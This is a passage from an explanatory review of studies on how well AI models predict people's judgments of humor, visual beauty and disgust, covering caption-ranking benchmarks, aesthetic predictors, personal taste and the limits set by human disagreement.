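A later benchmark, HumorBench, also tests explanations of captions. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) reports that models that do well on it also tend to do well on tests unrelated to humor. The rank correlation was 0.74 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.94 with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, after the researchers excluded models trained for those puzzles. Judging by its p-value, the second figure seems to come from only about six models. Still, it makes sense that explaining a caption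 largely requires reasoning, because one has to find the interpretation that makes the odd picture and the odd sentence fit together. Models have become much better at reasoning since mid-2025, so they are probably better at explaining jokes too.

It is also easier to agree on whether an explanation is right than on whether a joke is funny. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), evaluators scored explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness. When a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, did the same scoring, alpha was 0.565 for accuracy and 0.519 for completeness, far above the 0.124 for funniness at HaHackathon.

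Thousands of captions resolve the incongruity in a cartoon, but readers find most of them unfunny. A model that has learned to recognize these captions still has to learn which ones people enjoy.

### Ranking captions

Hessel and colleagues also showed models a finalist and an ordinary entry for the same cartoon and asked which one people had rated higher. Some finalists were chosen by the editors, and others were captions the crowd had rated especially highly. GPT-4 picked the crowd's favorite 73.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Three people, two of whom had co-written the paper, reached 83.7% on a sample of the same task.

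On the editors' choices, the same people scored only 64.6%. GPT-4 scored 68.2%, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 did slightly better. Their lead is not very impressive, because a smaller model that saw only the captions and no information about the cartoons scored 64.5%, about the same as the untrained people. It must have used a proxy, perhaps the style of caption that editors tend to choose.

Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, used the crowd's ratings to define two levels of difficulty for pairs of captions. The easier pairs combined a caption ranked 1st to 10th with one ranked 1000th to 1009th. The harder pairs combined a caption ranked 30th to 39th with one ranked 300th to 309th. They improved the descriptions of the cartoons, had a language model write out reasoning about each joke, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions, using the crowd's preferences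 as the right answers. Five experts connected to the contest, including cartoonists and editors, judged one easier and one harder pair from each of 50 contests.

| | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt only | 67% | 54% |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 82% | 63% |
| Experts, on average | 78% | 62% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert (Bob Mankoff) | 85% | 68% |

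Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, created the contest. With only 50 pairs of each kind per expert, a gap of a few points could easily be luck, so the fine-tuned model and the experts were about equally good.

The contest has more than 100 million ratings, yet the 5,580 pairs were enough to raise GPT-4o's score from 67% to 82%. This suggests that the model could already distinguish the features that make captions better or worse, and mainly had to learn how much this audience cares about each. The researchers also told the model to judge as a certain kind of reader would, but these persona prompts made little difference, perhaps because a description of a reader contains too little information about which captions that reader would like.

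Everybody did badly on the harder pairs, and one likely reason is that the right answers are unreliable. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, notes that a caption can have from a few dozen to a few thousand ratings on a scale of unfunny, somewhat funny and funny. Suppose those three answers count as 1, 2 and 3, each caption has 50 ratings, and the ratings of a caption have a standard deviation of 0.7. The difference between two captions' averages then has a standard error of about 0.14. If the true averages differ by 0.4, the ratings will almost never put the captions in the wrong order. If they differ by 0.1, the order will be wrong about a quarter of the time, so even a perfect model would score only about 76% on such pairs.

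These numbers are invented, and the real limit for the harder pairs could be higher or lower. The experts' scores also depend on their taste, because they chose the caption they found funnier rather than guessing which one the crowd preferred. They often disagreed with each other. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as alpha does, was 0.36 on the easier pairs and 0.23 on the harder ones. Their majority vote beat their average score in both columns, as expected if voting cancels out some of their personal taste. So when Zhou and colleagues call the model's ranking expert-level, they mean that it predicts the crowd's choices about as well as an expert's own taste does. An expert who had studied thousands of the crowd's choices might do better.

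#### Training on the reasoning behind a joke

In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models the steps that incongruity-resolution theory describes by training them on worked examples of how caption writers think. The model learns to identify what is out of place in the picture, then build an interpretation that makes sense of it, and finally judge the candidate interpretations by people's preferences. Mankoff is a co-author, and the worked examples draw on what professionals have written about their craft.

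Their model IRS-72B picked the better caption 76.1% of the time. According to The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026), this was the best result of any model in the comparison, and people without expertise averaged 65.6%. In the test by Hessel and colleagues, people did about as well at picking the editors' choices (64.6%) but much better at picking the crowd's favorites (83.7%). Whether a model is better than people therefore depends heavily on whose choices count as correct.

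IRS-72B did much worse on pairs further down the rankings. It was right on 62.6% of pairs with captions ranked around 10th and 1000th, and on 50.9% of pairs ranked around 30th and 300th, which is about chance. GPT-4o had reached 82% and 63% on similar pairs after fine-tuning on preferences. But an expert captionist who tried Vural and colleagues' pairs scored only 60% and 40%, well below the experts in the earlier study. The new pairs may have been harder, or one expert may be too few to tell. Either way, the results don't show that training on the reasoning works better than training on people's choices. The reasoning may help mostly with working out what a caption means. At matching captions to cartoons, IRS-72B reached 69.3%, compared with 94% for people in the original study.

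### How far a learned taste carries over

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, compared three audiences other than the people who rate *New Yorker* captions: users voting on jokes on Reddit, raters hired through the company Scale AI, and visitors to Humor Arena, a website where people compare one-liners by different models. They had a language model describe how the two jokes in each pair differed, and reduced thousands of these descriptions to 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humor. For each audience, they trained a simple statistical model to predict the preferred joke from these features.

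The table shows how often each model was right, both on its own audience and on the others. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Reddit | Scale AI raters | Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit votes could not predict what the other two audiences found funny. It may have learned what only Reddit's users enjoy, or what affects votes without making a joke funnier, since votes also depend on when a joke appears and how many people see it. The model trained on the Scale AI raters' choices must have learned some shared taste, since it did better on Reddit than on its own audience, probably because the hired raters' choices were noisier. Tikhonov and Ivanov found that a clear punchline and a subverted expectation mattered to all three audiences, while other features mattered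 only to some.

When they instead asked a language model directly which joke was better, it agreed with people only 41%, 32% and 37% of the time. Unless undecided answers counted as wrong, the model must have tended to pick the jokes that people liked less, because these scores are well below 50%. The successful method also used language models, but to score the jokes on the 17 features. The models could apparently recognize the features, but human choices were needed to find out how much each one mattered. Tikhonov and Ivanov used the same method to choose among jokes that models had written, and their system came first in English and Chinese at a 2026 competition.

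*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) supports the same conclusion using Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. People and three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) rated answers on several qualities and on overall funniness. The models' ratings often correlated better with people's on the individual qualities than on overall funniness.

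The kind of joke matters as well as the audience. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes Jestimator, a scorer that learned from *New Yorker* ratings to rank captions for cartoons it had not seen. When the researchers used it to rank replies in a conversation, its rankings ran opposite to those of a model that predicted how likely an audience was to laugh. This doesn't prove that Jestimator was wrong, since the audience was simulated, but in a later review the researchers agreed with the simulated audience more often. Skill at judging captions need not transfer to judging replies, because a good caption has to fit a strange picture and a funny reply has to fit what the other person just said.

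Some parts of humor may also be hard to put into words. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to an instruction, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model was given only the labels and had to work out the instruction. The first model then labeled new texts using the reconstructed instruction, and the concept counted as communicated if these labels nearly matched those from the original. The models could communicate surprise endings but not "comic voice", and the researchers' projections suggest that larger models will also reach a limit on comic voice. The researchers found the same for other concepts tied to identity and social groups.

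People showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with, so disagreement among people can't explain most of the failure. Giving the models examples helped only a little. This might be a problem for prompts that describe an audience's sense of humor, though a model trained on the audience's choices may not need the description.

### Predicting one person's pick

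In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players fill the blank on a prompt card with the funniest card in their hand. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) compared human players' picks with those of five models, from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek families. In each round, the model and the person chose from the same ten cards. The models matched the person's pick in 13 to 18% of rounds, while random guessing would match 10%. A simple baseline that chose cards by their overall popularity reached 19%.

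Pairs of models agreed in 21 to 45% of rounds, more often than the models agreed with people. The models also had habits unrelated to humor, such as DeepSeek picking the third card far too often and Grok the last. Because they favored different positions, this habit can't explain why they agreed with each other, and it probably lowered their agreement with each other as well as with people. The models also favored certain topics more than the players did. If models tend to pick the same things as funny and people don't share that taste, asking several models is a poor substitute for asking several people.

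The data don't measure how often two people would pick the same card from the same ten, so we can't tell whether 13 to 18% is a poor score. It would be not that bad if people agreed in 25% of rounds, but terrible if they agreed in 60%. The popularity baseline shows that at least 19% is possible. A more elaborate statistical model did only slightly better than the baseline, which may mean that little more is predictable without knowing the player, or only that it used the wrong features.

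To do much better, a model would presumably need to know something about the person. *Jokes Aside* (2026) describes an early attempt from 2019, in which Gultchin and colleagues worked with single words that people find funny. They took the numbers a language model uses to represent each word a person had found funny, and averaged them. This average summarizes the person's sense of humor, and the person is likely to enjoy new words that lie close to it. Joke recommenders such as Jester, whose ratings *SimBench* (2025) uses to test simulations of human behavior, also rely on a person's earlier reactions.

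Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, measured how much such knowledge helps, although the judge in their experiment was a model. Claude Opus 4.5 had to predict which of two cards GPT-4o would find funnier. The researchers used only rounds in which the two models reliably preferred different cards, so that Claude would fail if it followed its own preference. They tested it on 147 rounds, giving it more information each time:

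| What Claude Opus 4.5 had to go on | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Its own preference | 0.7% |
| An instruction to choose what the judge would like | 19.0% |
| The information that the judge was GPT-4o | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o's choices in earlier rounds | 72.8% |
| Those choices and GPT-4o's reasons for them | 82.3% |

Telling Claude who the judge was helped only a little, like the persona prompts in the caption study. Showing it what the judge had chosen helped a lot, and adding the reasons gained almost ten more points.

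However, the two models disagreed in every round, so Claude could have scored nearly 100% by always picking the card it found less funny. It may have learned something like that rule from the earlier choices, along with whatever they revealed about GPT-4o's taste. A human judge would also be harder to predict. A person may laugh at a card one evening and not the next, whereas Winter and Lakhany removed every round in which either model gave a different answer when they repeated the question.

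## Beauty: predicting ratings of faces, photographs and artworks

People agree fairly well about which faces and landscapes are beautiful, but much less about paintings and buildings. Models also predict ratings of faces and landscapes better than ratings of art. For many photographs, they can predict the average rating from the outputs of a neural network that was not trained on beauty or emotion. Learning one person's taste barely improves predictions of that person's ratings for ordinary photographs, compared with using the average rating, but it helps a lot for artworks.

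### How far people agree

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, 95 women rated 100 photographs of men's faces and 100 abstract paintings from 1 to 7, and rated them all again a week later. The second round let the researchers separate personal taste from noise, as Hönekopp had done for faces. The table shows the results for the women who judged by their own taste. Its last two rows apply the formula for the agreement limit to the variances above them, leaving out differences in how generously each woman rated overall.

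| | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 45% | 16% |
| Personal taste | 26% | 47% |
| Differences in generosity | 10% | 13% |
| Noise, including differences between sessions | 20% | 24% |
| Personal-taste index | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Limit for one woman's ratings, from shared taste only | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Limit for one woman's ratings, from shared and personal taste | 0.89 | 0.86 |

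A model based only on shared taste could predict one woman's ratings of faces fairly well, but would do badly on her ratings of abstract paintings. A model that also included her personal taste could predict both about equally well. Adding personal taste would therefore improve predictions much more for abstract paintings than for faces. This difference can't be seen in the average ratings, whose reliability was at least 0.92 for both kinds of picture.

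The remaining women judged by what they thought other people would like. Their average ratings of the faces correlated at 0.98 with the first group's averages, but for the paintings the correlation was only 0.64. Noise can't explain most of that gap, because both groups' averages were reliable. The women in the second group apparently knew which faces other women found attractive, but were much worse at guessing which abstract paintings others liked.

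The shares depend on the raters and on what they rate. Hönekopp found that shared and personal taste contributed about equally to ratings of faces, while the women in the later study shared more of their taste. They were mostly psychology students of similar age, and the researchers chose pictures to vary in appeal, which tends to raise the shared part. *Facial attractiveness*, a review, notes that personal taste matters more when the judges are ethnically mixed. It attributes about 25% of the variation in ratings to shared taste, 25% to personal taste and 50% to inconsistency in each judge's own ratings. With those figures, the limit from shared taste alone would be only 0.50.

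A study of twins by Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues also found a roughly even split. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder*, 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex non-identical twins rated 200 faces. Identical twins did not share much more of their personal taste than non-identical twins did, so the researchers concluded that personal taste comes mostly from experiences that even siblings don't share, rather than from genes. These may include the face of a first boyfriend or girlfriend.

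The twins had also rated scenes and abstract images. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*, reanalyzed all three sets of ratings after excluding people who rated inconsistently. Stable differences between people, including how generously they rated, accounted for 69% of the variance in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. Averaged over the three kinds of image, the ratings of identical twins correlated at 0.64, those of non-identical twins at 0.60, and those of unrelated people of the same sex and similar age at 0.54. Having the same genes, and usually the same childhood home, therefore raises the correlation between two people's ratings by only 0.10. This suggests that a model will learn little about a person's taste from a short description of their background.

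Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*, compared people's ratings of faces, natural landscapes, building exteriors, building interiors and artworks. They measured how well one person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's. Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, report these correlations as 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for buildings and 0.31 for artworks. People were about equally consistent with themselves on every kind of image, so the low agreement about art reflects differences in taste more than noise.

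Different people had rated each kind of image, so Vessel and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the same people rated both landscapes and the outsides of buildings. Agreement was again higher for landscapes. (Higashi has made a similar comparison across faces, art and jokes.) *Beautiful nature* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, describes the same pattern when people had to press keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen. Vessel suggests that judgments of faces and landscapes have more consequences in daily life, which leads people to value similar features, but the experiments don't test this explanation directly. Isik and Vessel found less agreement about artistic video clips of landscapes than Vessel and colleagues had found for photographs, so natural subject matter doesn't guarantee agreement.

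In *Warm, lively, rough?*, people rated the effects of artworks, such as how lively they seemed. Those who knew more about art agreed with each other no more than the others did, although Hume thought good judges would agree more. Regardless of how much they knew, people agreed fairly consistently on whether a whole artwork was warm or cold, happy or sad, and heavy or light, but not on most of the other terms. These are ratings of effects rather than of beauty, but they suggest that replacing the crowd with experts would not make beauty ratings much easier to predict.

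### How an aesthetic predictor works

An aesthetic predictor is a program that estimates how people would rate an image. People use such programs to select, edit and recommend photographs, and developers use the programs' scores to train image generators. Early researchers wrote programs to measure features that photographers care about, such as composition. Larger datasets later made it practical for neural networks to learn the features. The best known of these datasets is AVA, which Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin published in 2012, with scores for about 250,000 photographs from an online photography contest.

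Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, used a simple modern method that shows the main steps. They gave each photograph to a vision-language model with the instruction "Assess the aesthetics of this image." They then recorded the numbers inside one of the model's layers, rather than its answer, and averaged them over the pieces of the input. This gave one long list of numbers for each image, h₁, h₂ and so on, which are the image's *features*.

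The second step is a regression, which finds how much weight to give each feature:

> predicted score = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

There may be thousands of features and only a hundred rated images. An ordinary regression could then fit the ratings perfectly by giving huge weights to accidental patterns, and would fail on new images. Ryu and Yanaka used *ridge regression*, which penalizes large weights. It chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

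> sum of squared prediction errors + λ × sum of squared weights

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The regression changes only the weights and leaves the vision-language model as it was.

Predicting only the average rating loses information about how much annotators disagree. If half of them give a photograph 1 and half give it 5, its average is 3, the same as for a photograph that everyone gives 3. NIMA, an older predictor that researchers still use as a baseline, therefore predicts the share of annotators who would choose each score. Researchers can still calculate the average from this distribution. They can measure the prediction's error with the *earth mover's distance*, which counts how much of the predicted distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the real one. The distance between the two photographs' distributions is 2, because every rating of the first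 would have to move two points to match the second.

The last step is to test the predictor on images that it wasn't trained on, usually with *Spearman's rank correlation*. This compares the order in which the model and the annotators rank the images. If there are no ties, it is

> ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose annotators rank five photographs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four photographs are off by one place, so Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 0.80. A model that rates every photograph one point too high can still have a perfect rank correlation, so researchers often report a measure of accuracy as well.

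Users' comments can also help models predict ratings and, unlike scores, can explain what somebody liked about a picture. *VILA* (Ke, 2023) first trained a model on images paired with comments, then adapted it to ratings by adding a small component.

#### What the features contain

Ryu and Yanaka tested their method on AADB, a dataset of photographs with scores for overall quality and eleven attributes. The best rank correlation with the overall score was 0.727, using features from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from 2025. It was 0.722 for how well the main object stands out and 0.696 for vivid color. It was much lower for the rule of thirds, a guideline for placing the subject off-center (0.288), and for motion blur (0.188), though few photographs had a marked score for some of these attributes.

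Larger versions of Qwen3-VL did no better. The smallest, with about 2 billion parameters, reached 0.725 on the overall score, and the version with 8 billion reached 0.720. DINOv3, a vision network trained without text, reached at most 0.666. So training on text seems to have helped more than size did, at least in this range of sizes. But we can't tell how good 0.727 is without knowing the agreement limit.

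### Predictions from networks never trained on emotion

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, measured how much people agree in their ratings. They also tested 180 neural networks, most of them trained only on visual tasks such as recognizing objects and none trained to predict feelings. They recorded the features from every layer, then predicted each image's average human rating using regularized regression fitted to the other images.

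People rated one set of 900 photographs for how beautiful, pleasant (*valence*) and stirring (*arousal*) they were. A second set, from Vessel and colleagues, had ratings only for beauty. The table gives average results for 72 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

| Ratings | Correlation with the crowd average | Agreement limit | Share of explainable variance, as published | The same share, using the agreement limit |
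|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.69 | 0.98 | 51% | 49% |
| Valence | 0.66 | 1.00 | 45% | 45% |
| Beauty, first set | 0.75 | 0.99 | 57% | 56% |
| Beauty, second set | 0.67 | 0.93 | 61% | 52% |

The two shares differ because Conwell and colleagues divided the squared correlation by the square of the ratings' reliability instead of the reliability itself, which equals the square of the agreement limit. This matters little when ratings are very reliable, but it makes the published share too high for the second set. Averaged over the four rows, the networks explain about half of the explainable variance.

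The best purely visual network did better, with a published share of 73%. Some networks trained to match images with captions did better still, and the best of these, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, reached 87%. If the correction is about the same size for these networks, the figures fall to roughly 69% and 83%. CLIP had also trained on far more images, but networks trained with captions still did better when the researchers compared networks with the same design and training images.

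On the second set, the average network's predictions were closer to the crowd average than any single person's ratings were, though, as with jokes, this is a low standard for a model.

#### Where judgments of beauty come from

Many psychological theories explain feelings mainly by bodily changes or conscious thoughts about what one sees. The networks have neither, yet their features predict much of what people feel. Conwell and colleagues conclude that perception itself may contribute more to these feelings than such theories imply. A shorter account of the work, *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect* (Graham and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the brain may judge beauty at a stage close to perception.

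Several findings support the idea that visual training matters. Networks with random weights did much worse than trained ones, so the results don't come just from having many features. The deepest layers usually worked best, which contain more information about objects and scenes than about simple edges and colors. Among 24 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks, those trained to recognize objects or scenes did best. Networks trained without category labels did about as well as those trained with them (0.688 and 0.685 on average).

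But the regression learned which features to value from human ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can discover beauty by itself. The regression may have learned that people like lakes and dislike garbage, and used the features to tell which is in the picture. It would still work if people liked lakes because of how their bodies react to them, or because of memories. The networks trained without labels don't rule this out, because they can learn to group similar things without being told what the groups are.

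Another result suggests that much of what the regression learned was tied to particular content. When Conwell and colleagues trained it on landscapes from one image set, it predicted ratings of landscapes in the other at 0.45 to 0.47. When they trained it on faces, it predicted ratings of the general photographs at only 0.055. If the networks had a single feature for everything people call beautiful, the weights learned from faces should have carried over much better.

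The networks scored 0.88 at predicting average ratings of faces and 0.45 at predicting those of artworks. People agree less about art, which explains much of this gap. CLIP seemed to do far better on art, explaining a reported 92% of the explainable variance, but the 95% interval ran from 64% to 120%. Since no model can explain more than 100% of it, the data are too noisy to show how close CLIP came to the limit.

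*Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* used fairly simple visual features to predict how beautiful people found two films from moment to moment. A model trained on some viewers could predict the ratings of others, and a model trained on one film worked to some extent on the other. Predictions across viewers were worse for *Loving Vincent*, an artistic film, than for *Home*. So people share some preferences for visual features, but again agree less about art.

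When Conwell and colleagues trained a separate regression on each person's ratings, using about 224 images per person, the average correlation for beauty fell to 0.43. Individual correlations ranged from slightly negative to 0.67. People whose ratings were close to the group's were much easier to predict. The features may be better suited to common tastes than to unusual ones, but some people probably rated inconsistently, which would make them less typical and less predictable.

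### Predicting one person's taste

The usual way to build a personal predictor is to train a model on crowd averages and then fine-tune it on a few ratings by one person. Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*, argue that it is easier to go from individuals to groups. They describe each person by traits such as age, gender and education, and each group by the mix of its members' traits. Because a group's mix always lies between its members' traits, a model trained on individuals can interpolate to a group, while a model trained only on groups has to extrapolate to individuals, which is usually harder.

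They also prove a simple inequality for models that give everyone the same prediction:

> error against the average rating ≤ average error against each person's rating

Suppose Ana rates a photograph 2 and Ben rates it 4. A model that predicts 3 matches their average exactly but is off by 1 for each of them. A model can therefore predict average ratings perfectly without predicting anyone's own rating correctly, although a model that is nearly right about every individual must also be nearly right about the average.

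The experiments used two datasets that keep each annotator's ratings. PARA has 31,220 photographs with about 25 ratings each, and LAPIS has 11,723 artworks with about 24 each. Models trained on individual ratings predicted the crowd average about as well as the NIMA baseline, but models trained on averages did worse than the personal baselines at predicting individuals' ratings. The researchers then trained a model on the averages of many random subgroups, from two people up to everyone who had rated an image. This improved predictions by 20.9% for people not in the training data, without making predictions of the crowd average worse. The 20.9% compares two ways of training on groups, so it doesn't measure how much better it is to predict a person's ratings individually than to use the crowd average.

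#### Gains over the crowd average

Ryu and Yanaka's experiment measures that gain. For each of 200 people from each dataset, they trained a separate regression on 100 of that person's ratings and tested it on 50 other images. For comparison, they trained a regression on the crowd's average ratings of the images and tested it against the same person's ratings. The table shows the average rank correlations for a version of Qwen3-VL with about 4 billion parameters.

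| Method | Photographs (PARA) | Artworks (LAPIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for a score | 0.570 | 0.176 |
| Asking after showing ten of the person's ratings | 0.197 | 0.221 |
| Fine-tuning the model on 100 of the person's ratings | 0.578 | 0.153 |
| Regression on crowd averages | 0.603 | 0.420 |
| Regression on the person's ratings | 0.611 | 0.568 |
| Regression on the person's ratings, using only eleven attributes | 0.597 | 0.468 |

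The person's own ratings added only 0.008 for photographs, but 0.148 for artworks. Four other models gave similar results, with changes between about −0.005 and 0.008 for photographs and gains of around 0.15 for artworks. One reason for the small gain for photographs is that most people in PARA agreed closely with the crowd, which left little personal taste to learn. Ryu and Yanaka therefore repeated the test with the 50 people who agreed with the crowd least. For these people, a regression using Gemma 3, an open model from Google, improved from 0.422 to 0.463 after training on their own ratings.

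The eleven attributes, which came from AADB and included lighting and color harmony, were nearly enough to predict most people's ratings of photographs, but not of artworks. The model's features must contain something else that matters to people's taste in art. One person in LAPIS liked colorful abstract works and disliked realistic portraits. The regression fitted to that person's ratings reproduced these preferences, while the one fitted to crowd averages predicted higher ratings for finely detailed drawings.

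Comparing the results for artworks with the limits for the women who rated abstract paintings gives a very rough idea of how much remains to be learned. Those limits were 0.43 from shared taste alone and 0.86 with personal taste added. The regressions on LAPIS reached 0.42 and 0.57. If the limits for LAPIS are similar, the first regression learned nearly all of the shared taste, and the second learned only about a third of what personal taste could add. But LAPIS contains many styles besides abstract art, so people may agree more about its artworks, in which case the first regression missed more of the shared taste.

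On artworks, the regression on crowd averages did much better than the model's own answers. A vision-language model can evidently contain information about an artwork's appeal that doesn't show up in its answers. Ryu and Yanaka caution that finding such information with a regression doesn't show that the model uses it. They also used fairly simple methods to turn the model's text into a score, so better prompts or training might close some of the gap.

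Some older results overstate how well models predict personal taste because researchers pooled all users' ratings before calculating the correlation. If Ana gives everything high marks and Ben gives everything low marks, a model can get a good pooled score just by learning this difference. Ryu and Yanaka avoided the problem by calculating the correlation separately for each person. They also measured R², the share of the variance in a person's ratings that the predictions explain. For photographs, R² rose from 0.06 to 0.36 when the regression used the person's own ratings. The ranking hardly improved, so the regression had mostly learned how that person used the scale.

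Skill at predicting taste in photographs may not carry over to art either. PIAA-ICI, a specialized predictor trained on PARA, reached 0.620 on photographs, slightly better than the simple regression. It reached only 0.206 on artworks after being fine-tuned on each person's ratings of them.

#### Telling the model who the viewer is

If a model could use a person's age, gender or education instead, researchers would not have to collect 100 ratings from each person. Chen and colleagues found group differences in both datasets. Education made the most difference to how people distributed their scores, followed by experience with photography for the photographs and with art for the artworks.

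But knowing these traits seems to help little in predicting which pictures a person prefers. Ryu and Yanaka tested PIAA-ICI on photographs with and without five traits of the viewer, after fine-tuning it on 100 of the viewer's ratings. The rank correlation was 0.619 with the traits and 0.620 without them. Adding the traits raised R² from 0.392 to 0.424, so they did help somewhat in predicting the level of the scores. They might help more when a model has no other information about the viewer.

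In *AesBiasBench*, Li, Po and colleagues (2025) tested how 19 vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge images when told the viewer's age, gender or education. They gave the models the same images with different descriptions of the viewer, and asked about the images' quality, appeal and emotional effect. One measure of bias compares how often a model gives each answer for one group with how often it gives that answer overall. If a model calls 60% of images appealing for women and 50% for viewers in general, the difference of 10 percentage points adds to its bias score.

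All the models changed their answers somewhat depending on who the viewer was supposed to be, and smaller models generally changed them more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted more fear for women, for younger people and for people with less education. The models' answers about emotional effects were closest to women's by default, but moved closer to men's when the prompt mentioned gender.

A high bias score doesn't prove that a model is wrong, because groups can differ in taste. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the models' answers with those of people in each group, and found that larger models matched people better. But the benchmark's main alignment score subtracts the average over all groups from each group's score. It can show that a model matches women better than men, but not that giving the model the viewer's gender makes its predictions better than the crowd average. The benchmark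 is from 2025, and the models tested on it are much weaker than those of late 2026.

Researchers have since tried to learn more about each person. In *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026) observe that some images reveal personal preferences better than others, and that groups of people share some of those preferences. Choosing the more revealing images might therefore reduce the number of ratings a model needs.

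In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had a language model interview people instead, and found that their system predicted a person's ratings better than other people could. An interview can bring out reasons that ratings don't show, such as a dislike of portraits that seem to stare at the viewer. But other people may be easy to beat at this task, since the women who guessed how much others would like abstract paintings weren't very good at it, even though they only had to guess the general taste of people much like themselves.

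## Disgust: predicting what people find disgusting

Vision-language models can predict fairly accurately how disgusting people on average find a picture. They do about as well on disgust as on fear and sadness, and much better than on surprise. But researchers have studied predictions of disgust less thoroughly than predictions of humor or beauty. They usually include disgust as one of several emotions and report a single score for it, which probably reflects mainly reactions to wounds, filth and insects. There is much less evidence on disgust at sex or immoral conduct, and hardly any on how disgusted a particular person will be.

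### Three kinds of disgust

People use the word "disgusting" for moldy bread, for some sexual acts and for cheating a widow out of her savings. The Three Domain Disgust Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists often use, measures these reactions separately. Tybur, Çınar and colleagues (2018), in *Why do people vary in disgust?*, give a typical item for each kind:

- *pathogen disgust*: standing close to a person who has body odor;
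- *sexual disgust*: bringing someone you just met back to your room to have sex;
- *moral disgust*: forging someone's signature on a legal document.

On this account, each kind of disgust has its own function. *Predictors and memory consequences of dating decisions in a dating app-analogue study* summarizes these functions as avoiding disease, avoiding harmful sexual encounters and coordinating social interactions.

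A model could easily predict one kind of disgust well and another badly. Vomit, spoiled food and ticks are visible, so a model that recognizes them already has most of what it needs to predict pathogen disgust. Sexual disgust depends more on who is involved. Tybur and colleagues point out that the thought of a stranger's tongue in one's mouth is typically disgusting, but that the disgust disappears if the tongue is a partner's. To predict moral disgust, a model has to know what somebody did and which norm it broke. This isn't always visible, since a well-forged signature looks just like a real one.

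Even pathogen disgust depends partly on the person and the situation. In one study that Tybur and colleagues review, parents found their own baby's dirty diaper less disgusting than another baby's, even when they didn't know which was which. In another, people who had fasted for 15 hours showed weaker expressions of disgust at unappetizing food than people who had eaten, though the study had only 44 participants. This is why the formula for *disgusting* has to exclude people who are starving.

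Psychologists disagree about whether moral disgust is really disgust. *Disgust and Moral Wrongness Judgments* notes that physical and moral disgust both activate the muscle that raises the upper lip. But *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) cites critics who reply that people may make this face on purpose to show disapproval. Others hold that immoral acts disgust people only when they involve something physically disgusting or sexually deviant. *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust* contrasts this view with theories that give disgust a larger role in morality.

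Landy and Goodwin also note that "disgust" in everyday English partly means anger. This is a problem for text datasets, because an annotator may label "What my landlord did is disgusting" as "disgust" although the writer is furious, not nauseated. A model trained on many such labels could become good at detecting condemnation without learning much about what makes people feel sick.

### Predicting disgust at pictures

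In *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*, Kragel, Reddan and colleagues (2019) adapted a neural network for recognizing objects to make EmoNet, an early model of emotional reactions to pictures. According to Neuroscience News' *A computer that understands how you feel*, they had it sort 25,000 images into 20 categories, such as craving and horror. Kragel and colleagues report that it could accurately distinguish 11 categories of emotion, and conclude that an image's content is enough to predict the category of people's emotional ratings.

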